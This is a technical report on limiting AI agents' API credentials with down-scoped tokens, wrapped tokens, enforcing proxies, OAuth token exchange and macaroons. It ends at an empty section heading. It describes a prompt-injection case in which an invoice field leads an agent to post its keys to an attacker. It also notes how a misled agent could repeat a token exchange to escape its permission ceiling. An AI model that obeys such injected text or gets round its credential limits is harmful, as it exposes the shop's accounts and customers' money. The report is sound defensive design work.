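# Down-scoped and wrapped tokens: giving AI agents direct API access under an enforcing proxy

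## Why not simply give the agent an API key?

Down-scoped and wrapped tokens are two kinds of credential that let an AI agent use online services without holding a key that gives full access to them. An agent here is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, for instance by writing and running code. Both kinds of token are usually used with a policy-enforcing proxy ("the proxy"), which sits between the agent and the services it calls and allows, changes or refuses each request according to fixed rules. Engineers built most of these parts for web applications and cloud servers before there were AI agents, and are now adapting them to programs whose next action is hard to predict.

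### API calls, keys and tokens

An API (application programming interface) is the side of a service that other programs use. A program makes an API call by sending a request over the network. The request has a method, such as GET to read something or POST to submit something, then an address, some headers, and sometimes a body with further data. Since the service has to decide whether to obey, the request also carries a credential. The simplest credential is an API key, a long random string that the provider issues to a customer's account and that the customer's programs attach to every call:

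```
GET /invoices/customer-a/2026-11.pdf HTTP/1.1
Host: storage.example.com
Authorization: Bearer k7Qd2vX9...
```

The word "Bearer" in the last line identifies the token as a bearer token. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines this as a token that anyone who possesses it can use in every way that any other possessor can, without proving anything else. A service that receives one cannot tell the rightful program from a thief with a copy. Most API keys work the same way.

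OAuth, the standard behind most "allow this app to access your account" screens, grew out of problems with sharing credentials that grant broad access. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. If the customer shares her password, the printing service has to store it and can reach far more than the photos. She can't revoke that service's access without changing the password, which also cuts off every other service she gave it to. A break-in at any of these services exposes everything the password protects. Giving an agent an API key creates nearly the same problems.

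OAuth addresses this by separating four roles. The customer is the *resource owner*, the printing service is the *client*, and the site that hosts the photos is the *resource server*. The *authorization server*, which the photo site trusts, checks who the customer is, gets her approval and issues the client an access token. The client presents that token to the resource server and never receives the password. When an agent replaces the printing service, the agent is the client, the target API is the resource server, and the resource owner is the person or company the agent acts for.

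An access token has a scope, which is what it permits, and should have an audience, which is the service meant to accept it. OAuth writes scope as a list of strings. The authorization server may grant less than the client requested, but it must then return the granted scope to the client. The server also defines the strings, so a customer can't request a limit that the provider hasn't defined. Audience guards against what Jones and Hardt call token redirect, where an attacker takes a token issued for one service and presents it to another, which wrongly accepts it.

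### A support agent with two errands

Suppose an online shop runs a support agent, and customer A complains about a double charge. The agent must read customer A's invoices, which are stored in a bucket (a container for files at a cloud provider), and may then make refunds of up to $50 through a payments API. The storage provider can issue tokens that cover only part of a bucket. The payments provider offers a single key that allows any refund to anyone, along with everything else the shop can do on its account. The agent's code runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the shop's other systems.

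The quick solution is to put both keys in the agent's sandbox as environment variables, the named values that programs read when they start. Similar setups are common. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a figure of 45.6% for the share of organizations that run agents on shared API keys.

### Why agents call APIs directly

The shop could instead give the agent a fixed set of tools, such as one that fetches an invoice and one that makes a refund. The model writes a structured message naming a tool and its arguments, and the harness, the software around the model that runs its loop, passes the call on, so the model never handles a key. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the usual standard for such tools. A fixed set would work well for these two narrow tasks, but it works less well as the work gets broader.

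*Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala et al., 2026) tested agents on 729 tasks across three business platforms (ServiceNow, GitLab and ERPNext), using four models. Agents that had only a terminal and a file system, and wrote their own API calls, completed 73% to 79% of the tasks, depending on the model. Agents with off-the-shelf MCP tool catalogs completed 33% to 39%. One task, ordering an iPad Pro, shows why. The agent with the catalog found the item but had no tool for placing an order, so it filed a support ticket and failed. The terminal agent garbled its first requests and guessed some wrong addresses, but then it wrote the request to a temporary file, tried other addresses and placed the order.

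This result reflects what the tool catalogs left out. Bechard and colleagues used public MCP servers as they found them, and agents with ERPNext's seven general-purpose tools came much closer to the terminal agents' performance than agents with ServiceNow's 83 narrow ones did. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (Shi, Pang and Li, 2026) held the available actions constant and varied only whether the model saw them as MCP tools or as commands. Neither form was consistently better across six models and three simulated environments. With one mid-sized model, Qwen3-14B, commands scored 56.7 points to tools' 20.1 on household tasks, while tools scored 64.4 to commands' 59.5 on web shopping. The case for direct access therefore rests mainly on how much of an API the agent can reach, and much less on any inherent advantage of the command line.

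Giving an agent a separate tool for every operation in a large API fills the model's input with tool descriptions. Carey's *Code Mode: give agents an entire API in 1,000 tokens*, a February 2026 post from the network company Cloudflare, counts more than 2,500 endpoints (separately callable operations) in the company's own API. Describing them all as tools would take 1.17 million tokens (fragments of text the model reads, not access tokens). Cloudflare instead lets the model write code that searches the API's description and calls what it finds, which takes about 1,000 tokens. An earlier Cloudflare post, Varda and Pai's *Code Mode*, adds that models have seen enormous amounts of real code in training but only contrived examples of tool calls, and that code can pass one call's result straight to the next without sending it through the model.

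Another, simpler reason is that programmers have already written SDKs (libraries that wrap an API for a given programming language) and command-line programs for nearly every large service, and an agent with a shell can use them as they are. These programs read a credential from an environment variable or a configuration file. *MCP vs CLI for AI Agents* (2026) notes that command-line tools grant full capability by default, while MCP connectors expose only declared operations. An agent that tries one address after another until something works is useful for ordering an iPad, but alarming when it has the shop's payments key in its environment.

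### What happens to a key in the sandbox

Customer A could steal the payments key through an invoice. The shop prints a free-text "order reference" on each invoice, and customer A uses that field to ask whatever software reads the file to run a diagnostic command before going on. When the agent opens the invoice, the model receives this request in the same stream of text as the shop's own instructions. If the model complies, the command reads the environment variables and posts them to a server that customer A controls. Customer A can then call the payments API from home, where the sandbox can't restrict the calls. Hiding instructions in material an agent reads, in order to redirect its actions, is called prompt injection. A model may well refuse such instructions, but the shop can't be sure that it always will.

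Keys also leak without an attacker. A script may fail and print its request headers, and the harness then feeds that output back to the model and saves the transcript, leaving the key in a log that a dozen employees can search. Jones and Hardt warned of a similar leak in 2012, advising against putting tokens in web addresses because browsers and servers record them. An agent may also write the key into a source file and commit it. *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), an annual report by GitGuardian, a company that scans code for exposed credentials, counted 28,649,024 new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, 34% more than the year before. That count covers all public commits, whether people or software wrote the code, so it shows that keys leak easily but is little evidence of how often agents leak them from sandboxes.

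The key also outlasts the task. The refund takes a couple of minutes, but the key works until somebody revokes it, and people are slow to do that. When GitGuardian retested credentials that had been valid in 2022, more than 64% still worked in January 2026. Jones and Hardt recommend lifetimes of an hour or less for bearer tokens, to limit the harm a leaked one can do.

The shop can also lose money if nobody steals the key. The agent might misread $45.00 as $4,500, or customer A's paragraph might ask for a large refund instead of the key. The payments API would pay out in both cases because the key is genuine.

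### Least privilege, complete mediation and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles, two of which apply directly to the shop's problem. Under *least privilege*, each program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", chiefly to limit the damage from an accident or error. An agent that needs to refund $50 but holds a key to the whole account has far more privilege than its job requires.

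*Complete mediation* requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder conclude that a system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request, and that it should be wary of reusing the result of an earlier check because the authority may have changed since. A bare API key meets this principle only minimally. The payments API checks on every call that the key is genuine and allows the request, but this key allows everything, and nothing checks whether a refund belongs to the agent's current task.

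The large refund that customer A asks for illustrates a third idea, the *confused deputy*, which is a program tricked into using its own authority for someone else's ends. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from the timesharing company Tymshare. A compiler there kept statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write to that directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were lost.

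Hardy traces the loss to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own permission, with no way to specify which to use for a given file. Hardy argues that checking for forbidden file names would have been hopeless, since the compiler's code was correct when written and became wrong only when someone added the permission. He preferred to fix this with capabilities. A capability is a single object that both identifies a file and authorizes the program to write to it, so users can give the program access only to files they can already access themselves.

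An agent is the same kind of deputy because it acts with the shop's authority while handling customer A's text. Nobody at Tymshare stole a credential from the compiler, so hiding the compiler's permission more carefully would not have helped. This is why agents need two separate protections.

### Down-scoped tokens and wrapped tokens

A **down-scoped token** is derived from a stronger credential and accepted by the target API or the proxy, but it has fewer rights and usually a short life. For the shop's storage bucket, a trusted service called the broker keeps the strong credential and obtains a token that can read customer A's folder and nothing else, for perhaps fifteen minutes. The agent may hold that token in plain text. Similarly, when a user connects an agent to Cloudflare's server for its own API, the server narrows the token to the permissions the user has selected, according to Carey.

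A **wrapped token** stands in for a real credential, meaning the key or token that the target API accepts. It may be ciphertext, a reference or a placeholder, and it is useless until the proxy replaces it. Wrapping keeps the real credential from the agent. The payments provider offers nothing narrower than its one key, so the broker cannot down-scope it. Instead, the agent puts a wrapped token where the key would go, its SDK sends the request as usual, and the proxy swaps in the real key before forwarding the request.

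Wrapping by itself leaves the rights of the key untouched. A proxy that attaches the payments key to whatever request arrives has become Tymshare's compiler, and the $50 limit has to come from a rule that the proxy applies before it makes the swap. The arrangements differ in what they leave open to a thief who has copied the contents of the sandbox and to an agent that an invoice has misled:

| In the sandbox | What a thief elsewhere can do | What a misled agent can do |
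|---|---|---|
| The payments key itself | Anything on the account, until someone revokes the key | The same |
| A wrapped payments key; the proxy has no refund rule | Nothing, if the proxy accepts requests only from the sandbox | Anything on the account |
| A wrapped payments key; the proxy enforces the $50 limit | Nothing, on the same condition | Make refunds within the limit |
| A down-scoped storage token | Read customer A's invoices until the token expires | The same |

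Some designs don't use a stand-in at all. Varda and Pai describe a sandbox with no internet access, where the agent's code calls ready-made objects that pass each request to a supervisor outside, which holds the access tokens and adds them. They consider this much cleaner than filtering traffic with a proxy, because legitimate requests may be hard for a filter to recognize and the filter's rules may be hard for the model to predict. The objection is fair, but their approach requires the agent to write code that uses those objects, whereas an existing SDK or command-line program that sends ordinary web requests can go through a proxy with little or no change.

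"Wrapped" has no standard meaning, and HashiCorp's Vault, a server that stores secrets for other programs, uses the word differently from this report. Vault's *Response wrapping* documentation describes a feature that protects a secret in transit. Vault puts its response inside a single-use token and sends the token instead. The recipient unwraps it once to get the original secret. If the token is already unwrapped, somebody intercepted it, and the recipient can raise the alarm. After unwrapping the token, the recipient holds the real secret, which a wrapped token for an agent is meant to prevent.

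### What the design trusts

The shop's security depends on separating the parts it trusts from the parts it doesn't. The untrusted parts include the model's choices and everything in the sandbox, such as the agent's code, any packages it installs, the files it opens and the environment variables. The shop assumes that customer A can use prompt injection or a malicious package to read every byte in the sandbox and control every request that leaves it. The design is the same whether a harmful call starts as an attack or as a mistake by the model.

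The broker and the proxy are on the trusted side. They hold the strong credentials and the rules, run outside the sandbox, and don't let the model change the rules. The storage provider must also honor the limits in the tokens it issues. An attacker who breaks into the broker or the proxy gets everything, so both are attractive targets, and the shop has moved its keys from a place it cannot defend to one it might be able to defend. The argument for the move is that a proxy can be a small program with fixed behavior. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted protection mechanisms to be as simple and small as possible because ordinary use rarely reveals their flaws, so someone has to find them by reading the code line by line. An engineer can check a proxy that way, but nobody can yet do the same for a language model.

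## How is a broad credential exchanged for a narrow, short-lived one?

A broker usually gets a down-scoped token by handing a stronger token to an issuer and asking for a weaker one. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) defines the request and response messages but leaves open how strong the new token may be, so most of the safety comes from rules that the issuer adds.

### The request and the answer

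Suppose that Maya, a clerk in the shop's support team, opens customer A's complaint and starts the agent on it. The broker wants a token that lets the agent read invoices on Maya's behalf. It already has a token that identifies Maya, from when she signed in, and another that identifies the agent. It sends both to the shop's authorization server, in a request like this one (with the web encoding removed for legibility):

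```
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: auth.shop.example
Authorization: Basic ...
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:token-exchange
&subject_token=MAYAS_TOKEN
&subject_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&actor_token=AGENTS_TOKEN
&actor_token_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:token-type:access_token
&audience=invoice-store
&scope=invoices.read
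```

The *subject token* represents the person on whose behalf the broker is asking, and the *actor token* represents whoever will use the new token. The actor token, `audience` and `scope` are optional. `audience` identifies the target service by name, and `resource` identifies it by web address.

A request that names several services and several scopes is a request for every scope at every service. A broker that requested `read` and `refund` for both the invoice store and the payments API would be requesting four rights when the agent needs two. The broker can avoid this by making a separate exchange for each service.

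The authorization server must validate both tokens. It normally also checks the broker's own credentials in the `Authorization` header. Jones and colleagues leave that check to each deployment, but they warn that without it anyone who steals a token can exchange it for others. The server returns `invalid_request` if either token is invalid or its own policy forbids the exchange, and `invalid_target` if it won't issue a token for the named service. Otherwise it returns the new token, usually with its lifetime in seconds.

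Maya's token stays valid after the exchange, with the same permissions as before, so the broker has to keep it out of the sandbox. Revoking it doesn't necessarily cancel the new token, which is one reason to keep the new token's life short.

### Acting as Maya or acting for Maya

Many issuers write access tokens as JSON Web Tokens (JWTs), which are signed lists of statements called claims. Decoded, the agent's new token might contain:

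```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.shop.example",
  "aud": "invoice-store",
  "sub": "maya@shop.example",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "scope": "invoices.read",
  "exp": 1796429700
}
```

The `sub` claim names Maya as the subject and the `act` claim names the agent as the actor, so the token shows the invoice store that the agent is acting for Maya. This is *delegation*. If the issuer left out `act`, the result would be *impersonation*. The store would treat the agent as Maya, and its log would attribute everything the agent read to her. An impersonation token can still have a narrow scope and a short life, but it doesn't identify the agent. The issuer can choose between delegation and impersonation if the request includes an actor token, but must use impersonation if it doesn't.

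Before the exchange, Maya's own token can include the claim `"may_act": {"sub": "support-agent"}`, which identifies the support agent as eligible to act for her. The authorization server can then refuse to let any other program exchange her token.

If the support agent passes part of the job to a second agent, the issuer can nest one `act` claim inside another, with the current actor outermost. The standard requires services to ignore the earlier actors when deciding on access, so the chain is only useful as history. *AIP* (2026), a proposal for an agent identity protocol, says token exchange leaves "no record of the original authorization chain", but this is true only when the issuer doesn't write nested `act` claims.

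Practice is still uneven. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard from April, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications define no consistent way to represent actors when agents work for people across organizations. Otsuka and colleagues write that when companies apply unmodified OAuth to agents, the agent either replays the user's token or gets a broad static key. In both cases the company can no longer tell who did what.

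### The issuer's policy does the narrowing

The server doesn't have to return a weaker token than it received. Jones and colleagues mention a more narrowly scoped token as one possible outcome and a different kind of token as another. In their two worked examples with decoded tokens, the scope is `orders profile history` both before and after the exchange, and the new token expires later than the original, by 50 minutes in one example and 59 in the other. These examples are meant to illustrate the format, but they are valid exchanges. The standard suggests limiting scope and lifetime to protect against abuse, but doesn't require it.

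*Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on delegation among AI agents, distinguishes recording a chain of delegation from narrowing it. Authority may pass from a user to a coordinating agent, then to a sub-agent and a tool, and it should narrow at each step. An `act` claim records the steps but doesn't narrow the authority. In OAuth, somebody has to program the narrowing into the authorization server because, as *AIP* points out, only that server can narrow a scope, and only when it issues the token. Some other token formats let the holder narrow the scope.

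Scope strings are also coarse. `invoices.read` covers every customer's invoices, and the shop would need a separate string for each customer to limit a token to one customer's invoices. Cloud providers avoid this by letting the broker attach a small policy document to the exchange.

### The intersection rule, applied to customer A's invoices

Google Cloud calls its version of this document a *Credential Access Boundary*. It follows a simple rule:

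**effective rights = rights of the source credential ∩ rights named in the boundary**

The symbol ∩ means intersection, so the new token has only the rights that both the source credential and the boundary allow. According to Google Cloud's *Create a downscoped short-lived credential*, a boundary "can subtract permissions from a principal" but can't add any. If the source credential can read, create and delete files and the boundary allows only reading, the new token can only read. If the source credential can't read files, a boundary that allows reading doesn't let the new token read them. A careless boundary therefore can't grant more than the source credential holds, but this limit offers little protection if the source credential can do everything.

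For the shop, an administrator first creates a service account (an identity for a program) that can read the whole `invoices` bucket. The broker gets an ordinary access token for that account and writes a boundary for customer A, in the format that Google Cloud's *Credential Access Boundaries overview* describes:

```json
{
  "accessBoundary": {
    "accessBoundaryRules": [
      {
        "availableResource":
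          "//storage.googleapis.com/projects/_/buckets/invoices",
        "availablePermissions": ["inRole:roles/storage.objectViewer"],
        "availabilityCondition": {
          "expression":
            "resource.name.startsWith('projects/_/buckets/invoices/objects/customer-a/')"
        }
      }
    ]
  }
}
```

`availableResource` names the only bucket the token can access. `availablePermissions` specifies a role, in this case one for viewing files, and the token can have at most that role's permissions. The condition restricts those permissions to files whose names begin with `customer-a/`.

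The final slash in that prefix matters because the condition only compares characters. Without the slash, it would also match `customer-ab/`. Some of Google's sample programs demonstrate the feature with a prefix that can also be too broad, the first three letters of the requested file's name. A shop that copied this code would get the prefix `cus` and give the agent access to every customer's folder.

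The broker then sends the source token and the boundary to Google's Security Token Service. The request uses the RFC 8693 grant type, with the source token as the subject token and the boundary in a field called `options`, which RFC 8693 doesn't define. Google lists no field for an actor token, so the new token represents the service account and identifies neither Maya nor the agent. The broker therefore has to keep its own record of who asked for what. Google also lists no field for a lifetime, and its sample response shows a lifetime of an hour, so this step alone may not give the shop the fifteen minutes it wanted.

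Google recommends a faster variant, though so far only Java has library support for it. The broker fetches cryptographic material once, then generates down-scoped tokens itself for a set period, such as an hour, without calling Google's server for each one. It can choose a new boundary for every token. Google calls this variant "client-side", but the client must be the broker, because an agent that obtained the material could write its own boundaries.

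### Why reading works and listing fails

On the first run, the shop would probably discover a flaw in the boundary above. The agent doesn't have the file names of customer A's invoices, so it starts by listing the folder, and Google rejects the request.

Cloud Storage treats reading a file as an operation on the file, but listing files as an operation on the bucket. When the agent asks to read `customer-a/2026-11.pdf`, `resource.name` is the full name of that file, and the condition is true. When the agent asks for a list, `resource.name` is `projects/_/buckets/invoices`, which doesn't begin with the longer string in the condition. The condition is therefore false, even if the agent asked only for names beginning with `customer-a/`.

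Google Cloud documents the problem and gives a fix, which is to check the prefix of the list request as well:

```
resource.name.startsWith('projects/_/buckets/invoices/objects/customer-a/') ||
api.getAttribute('storage.googleapis.com/objectListPrefix', '')
   .startsWith('customer-a/')
```

The two bars mean "or". The added part accepts a list request if the prefix the agent filtered by begins with `customer-a/`. If the agent lists the bucket without a filter, the prefix is empty and Google still refuses. The agent therefore needs to know which prefix to use, and the harness or the broker should supply it with the token. Otherwise, someone debugging the failure may remove the condition, which would let the agent read everyone's invoices.

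Google also limits each boundary to ten rules and each credential to one boundary, and the mechanism works only for Cloud Storage. These limits appear stable, as Google Cloud's *IAM release notes*, which run to August 22, 2026, record no change to them. The most recent entry about boundaries is from August 2023, when Google dropped a requirement about how customers configure their buckets. For its other services, Google suggests creating several service accounts with different roles. That works for a few fixed jobs but is clumsy if every task needs different rights.

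### AWS session policies and GitHub installation tokens

Amazon Web Services (AWS) applies the same rule much more widely. A program can take on a *role*, a set of permissions, by calling AssumeRole, which returns temporary credentials. If the caller includes a *session policy*, the credentials have only the permissions that appear in both the role and the policy. AWS's *Permissions for AssumeRole, AssumeRoleWithSAML, and AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity* gives the example of a role that can list, read, write and delete files in one bucket. The session policy omits deletion, so the temporary credentials can't be used to delete files.

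A session policy uses AWS's ordinary policy language and can be very specific. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), a design for controlling agents that manage cloud infrastructure, restricts a session to adding an inbound rule to one particular firewall group. The main constraint is length. According to AWS's *AssumeRole*, the text of the policies can't exceed 2,048 characters, and a separate limit applies to their compressed size, so a request can fail even if its text is short enough. Listing has to be handled separately here too, because AWS attaches the permission to list to the bucket and the permission to read to the files inside it.

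AWS credentials of this kind last between 15 minutes and 12 hours, with a default of one hour. A role's maximum may be lower, and a program that uses one role to take on another gets at most an hour. Even 15 minutes is much longer than many API calls need. *Sovereign Execution Broker* uses 60-second tokens for Kubernetes, but its AWS credentials last 15 minutes because AWS doesn't allow a shorter lifetime.

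GitHub has a simpler exchange for GitHub Apps, which are integrations that an account's owner installs and grants certain permissions. The app signs a JWT with its private key and trades it for an *installation access token*. The request can name up to 500 repositories and a set of permissions, all within what the owner granted. The permission levels are broad. *GitHub App*, from the documentation for the secrets manager fnox, lists them as read, write and admin. The request can't limit the token to particular files or branches, so a token for fixing a typo in one file can rewrite every file in the repository, unless other GitHub rules prevent it. The token lasts an hour, and the broker can't shorten that.

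| | What the broker can narrow | How finely | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud boundary | Permissions in Cloud Storage | Ten rules, each for one bucket, with conditions on file names | An hour in Google's example |
| AWS session policy | Permissions of a role, across AWS services | Single actions on single resources, if the policy fits in 2,048 characters | 15 minutes to 12 hours |
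| GitHub installation token | Repositories and permissions of an app | Up to 500 named repositories, with broad permission levels | One hour |

If the broker leaves the session policy out of a request to AWS, it gets a token with the full rights of the role. If it leaves the repositories and permissions out of a request to GitHub, the token gets all of the app's access. A bug that drops one optional field therefore produces a token that works but has far too much access. The broker can guard against this by refusing to send a request without the field. It can also check GitHub's response, which lists the token's actual permissions.

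### Cutting the token to the user's rights

So far the intersection has involved the source credential and the boundary, and neither depends on Maya. Suppose the shop lets clerks see only the invoices of customers in their own country. The service account can read all of them. If the broker issues a token for whichever customer Maya mentions, she can get invoices through the agent that the shop would refuse to show her directly. The agent becomes a confused deputy for its own user, with no injected instructions involved. AWS warns of the underlying behavior in its documentation: when someone takes on a role, AWS ignores the permissions that person had before and looks only at the role and the session policy. The broker therefore needs a rule with another term:

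**effective rights = rights of the user ∩ rights of the agent ∩ rights granted for the task**

*An AI agent is not a service app* (2026), from the identity software company Okta, demonstrates the consequences of leaving out the user. Okta's staff built a finance server with three scopes: reading one's own salary, reading everyone's, and changing anyone's. Charlie, an engineer, had only the first. Alice, who plans compensation, had both reading scopes, and Bob, in the chief financial officer's office, had all three. Each used an agent to request access to their own salary, then to everyone's as well, and then also the right to change salaries.

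Okta ran the requests under two arrangements. In the first, the agent used the identity of an ordinary service application and made a plain RFC 8693 exchange. It received every scope it asked for, and three of the resulting tokens exceeded the user's rights. One let Charlie's agent read the whole payroll, another let it change the payroll, and the third let Alice's agent change salaries she was only allowed to read. In the second arrangement, the agent had its own identity and used Cross-App Access, a protocol Okta helped write. Under this protocol, the agent first gets a signed assertion naming itself and the user, then exchanges it for an access token. The server refused all three excessive requests. Bob was entitled to everything he requested and received it under both arrangements.

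The decoded tokens show details that Okta's summary omits. Charlie's excessive token names him as the subject and has no `act` claim, so nothing in it shows the payroll server that an agent was involved. Under Cross-App Access, the assertion for the same request makes the delegation visible by naming both Charlie and the agent, but it still lists the scope for reading everyone's salary. The finance server's authorization server refused the request at the next step, after a policy check compared it with Charlie's rights.

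This is a vendor's demonstration of its own product on a server it configured itself. It shows that the mistake is easy to make, but not how common it is. It also doesn't show that plain token exchange must fail this way. RFC 8693 allows the issuer to check the user's rights before responding, but Okta's service-application setup didn't make that check.

*Secure agent permissions with Vault*, a tutorial from Vault's maker HashiCorp, does include the user in a plain exchange. In its example, a developer named Danielle has broad access to her team's secrets and wants an agent to review code. An administrator limits the agent to reading secrets used for code repositories, and each session's token names the single secret that the session needs. Vault allows a request only if Danielle's rights, the agent's limit and the session's token all permit it. Danielle can read the production database password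 and overwrite the repository secret, but Vault refuses both to the agent acting for her.

The tutorial's code also shows how easily such a scheme can fail. HashiCorp promises token lifetimes of minutes, but the sample tokens last a day (86,400 seconds). The exchange code adds an `act` claim only if the request includes an actor token, and Vault applies the agent's ceiling only to tokens with that claim. The script that launches the agent also leaves Danielle's own token and the application's secret in environment variables that the agent inherits. A misled agent could apparently repeat the exchange without the actor token, escape its ceiling and request the production password. The shop can prevent this by requiring the actor token and running the exchange in a broker outside the sandbox. Even then, the secret that the agent reads from Vault is itself a GitHub token, and Vault's rules do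 not limit what that token can do at GitHub.

Harness (2026), a company that sells software for building and deploying code and is unrelated to the harness around a model, checks the parent credential more strictly. When a pipeline starts an agent, the platform derives a token for that run from the rights of the person who triggered it. It creates the token only if it can confirm that the person has every permission requested. Otherwise, it returns an error that names the missing permission. OAuth also permits an issuer to return a token with fewer permissions than requested, but an agent might then get halfway through a job before discovering what it lacks.

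Harness checks again whenever the agent uses the token. Its access control first decides whether the person may perform the action, and a filter then rejects anything outside the token's list. The company says it applies the person's current permissions to every request. If Maya's employer removed one of her permissions during a run, her agent would lose it too, whereas a token from an ordinary exchange may keep working until it expires. A typical grant lets the agent run one named pipeline. Agents can't create, edit or delete unless someone explicitly requests that power. The platform deletes each run's token when the run ends, and none lasts longer than a day.

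Harness can do this because it runs both the issuer and the API, so it can look up what each person is allowed to do. A broker in front of another company's API often can't look up those permissions. The per-run tokens cover only Harness's own resources, and the company uses a separate gateway to restrict what agents do with outside tools such as Jira. This account comes from Harness itself and includes no test of how well the token checks work.

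### What an exchange can't narrow

Every method so far depends on the target API's provider, so none helps with the shop's single payments key. Even Google, which has a well-developed mechanism for files, doesn't extend it to its other services.

Where a provider does offer scopes, they usually limit the kind of action but few of its details. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of `email.send`, which permits sending mail without specifying the recipient, content or task. A payments scope such as `refunds.create` would have the same weakness. An agent that misread $45.00 as $4,500 could still issue the larger refund with a token limited to that scope.

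HashiCorp's tutorial uses a more expressive format, putting each session's grant in a claim called `authorization_details`. The claim comes from an OAuth extension named Rich Authorization Requests and can hold structured data. A payments provider could define an entry for "refund customer A, at most $50", but it would have to check that entry on every call, and the shop can't define or check the entry for it. Vault's own entries have only a type, a path and a list of permitted operations, with no field for an amount.

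A list of permissions can't express some limits. *Bounded Agents* describes a token that allows an agent to read documents and send email. The agent may need both permissions, but together they let it email a confidential document to a stranger, and the token can't forbid that combination. A token also doesn't change according to what the agent has already done. Even if the payments provider issued a token for refunds of up to $50, the agent could issue a $50 refund every second until the token expired, unless something outside the token tracked the refunds.

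## Can an agent narrow a token itself before passing it on?

Suppose the support agent hands part of its work to a sub-agent, which reads customer A's invoices and looks for the double charge. The sub-agent doesn't need the right to make refunds, and if it had that right, text hidden in an invoice could trick it into making one. With token exchange, each narrower token requires another request to the issuer. Some token formats instead let the main agent's own software make the narrower token without contacting anyone. This is called *offline attenuation*, where attenuation means adding restrictions to a token that its next holder can't remove.

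The best-known format of this kind comes from *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014). *Macaroons* compares three ways for a go-between to give someone limited access to a service. The go-between can forward the requests itself, as a proxy does. It can ask the service for a new, narrower credential, much as in token exchange. Or it can derive a narrower credential from the one it holds. Birgisson and colleagues favor the third, because the other two add delay and require more trust in the go-between.

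### How a macaroon works

A macaroon is a bearer token with three parts: a random identifier (the *nonce*), a list of restrictions (the *caveats*), and a tag that protects both from tampering. The tag is computed with HMAC, a standard function that takes a secret key and a message and returns a short code. Anyone who has the key can recompute the code, but nobody can feasibly compute the code for a new message without the key, or work out the key from a code.

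The issuer keeps a root key *k* and computes the first tag from the nonce. Each caveat then produces a new tag, with the previous tag as the key:

```
s(0) = HMAC(k, nonce)
s(i) = HMAC(s(i-1), caveat i)
```

The macaroon contains only the last tag. A verifier that knows *k* recomputes this tag, starting from the nonce and applying the listed caveats in order, and compares the result with the tag it received. If they match, it checks each caveat against the request and refuses the request if any fails.

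Any holder can add a caveat using only the current tag, *s(n)*, which is part of the macaroon. Removing the last caveat requires the tag for the shorter list, *s(n−1)*, which the macaroon doesn't contain. That tag was the HMAC key used to produce *s(n)*, and HMAC is designed to prevent anyone from recovering the key from the output.

### Narrowing the invoice agent's token

For this example, suppose that the shop's proxy issues and checks macaroons for the file store, and that customer A's folder now holds letters as well as invoices. The proxy gives the main agent a macaroon for the whole folder. At 14:30 the main agent's code adds three caveats for the sub-agent, so that it can only read, only from the invoices folder, and only for five minutes:

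```
Issued by the proxy:
  s0 = HMAC(k,  "nonce 9c41...")
  s1 = HMAC(s0, "path starts with customer-a/")

Added by the main agent:
  s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation is read")
  s3 = HMAC(s2, "path starts with customer-a/invoices/")
  s4 = HMAC(s3, "time is before 14:35")
```

The code has to write the five-minute limit as a clock time, because the macaroon doesn't record when the main agent added the caveat. The sub-agent receives the nonce, the four caveats and `s4`.

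Suppose an invoice misleads the sub-agent into trying to delete a letter. If the sub-agent removes "operation is read" and sends the rest with `s4`, the proxy computes a different tag and refuses the request. The sub-agent can't compute the right tag because that requires `s1`, which it never received. It could add the caveat "operation is delete" and compute a valid new tag, but the proxy would still refuse, because no request can be both a read and a delete. The sub-agent can only make its token weaker, for instance before passing it to a third agent.

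But the main agent still holds the broader token, `s1`. If both agents run in one sandbox and the sub-agent can read the main agent's files or memory, it can take `s1`. Narrowing a token therefore protects the shop only if something also isolates the sub-agent from the main agent.

An agent can't narrow a plain JWT this way because, as *AIP* notes, any change after the issuer signs it breaks the signature. Macaroons rely on HMAC for their security, and López-Alt (2013) studied that security formally in *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials*. In Birgisson and colleagues' Python prototype, adding a caveat took only 55 microseconds and checking a macaroon took 96.

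### Caveats that another service must confirm

The proxy can check a path or a time by itself, but it may not be able to check whether Maya, the clerk, is still signed in. A *third-party caveat* requires proof from another service that can. The software that adds the caveat generates a new key and encrypts it twice, once for the outside service and once for the verifier. The sub-agent takes the first copy to the outside service, which decrypts it, checks that Maya is signed in and uses the key to issue a second, usually short-lived macaroon. The sub-agent sends both macaroons with its request. The verifier decrypts its copy of the key and uses it to check the second macaroon, so the verifier and the outside service never have to contact each other.

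The cloud company Fly.io attaches such a caveat to its customers' tokens. *Macaroons Escalated Quickly*, a post on the company's blog, explains that a token works only with proof from Fly.io's login service, which makes the token itself almost safe to email. The post also describes a Slack bot that authorizes requests in the same way, even though Fly.io's platform has no connection to Slack. A shop could require a supervisor's approval like this, but the sub-agent would then need a network connection to get each proof and would lose part of the benefit of working offline.

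### What Fly.io learned from running macaroons

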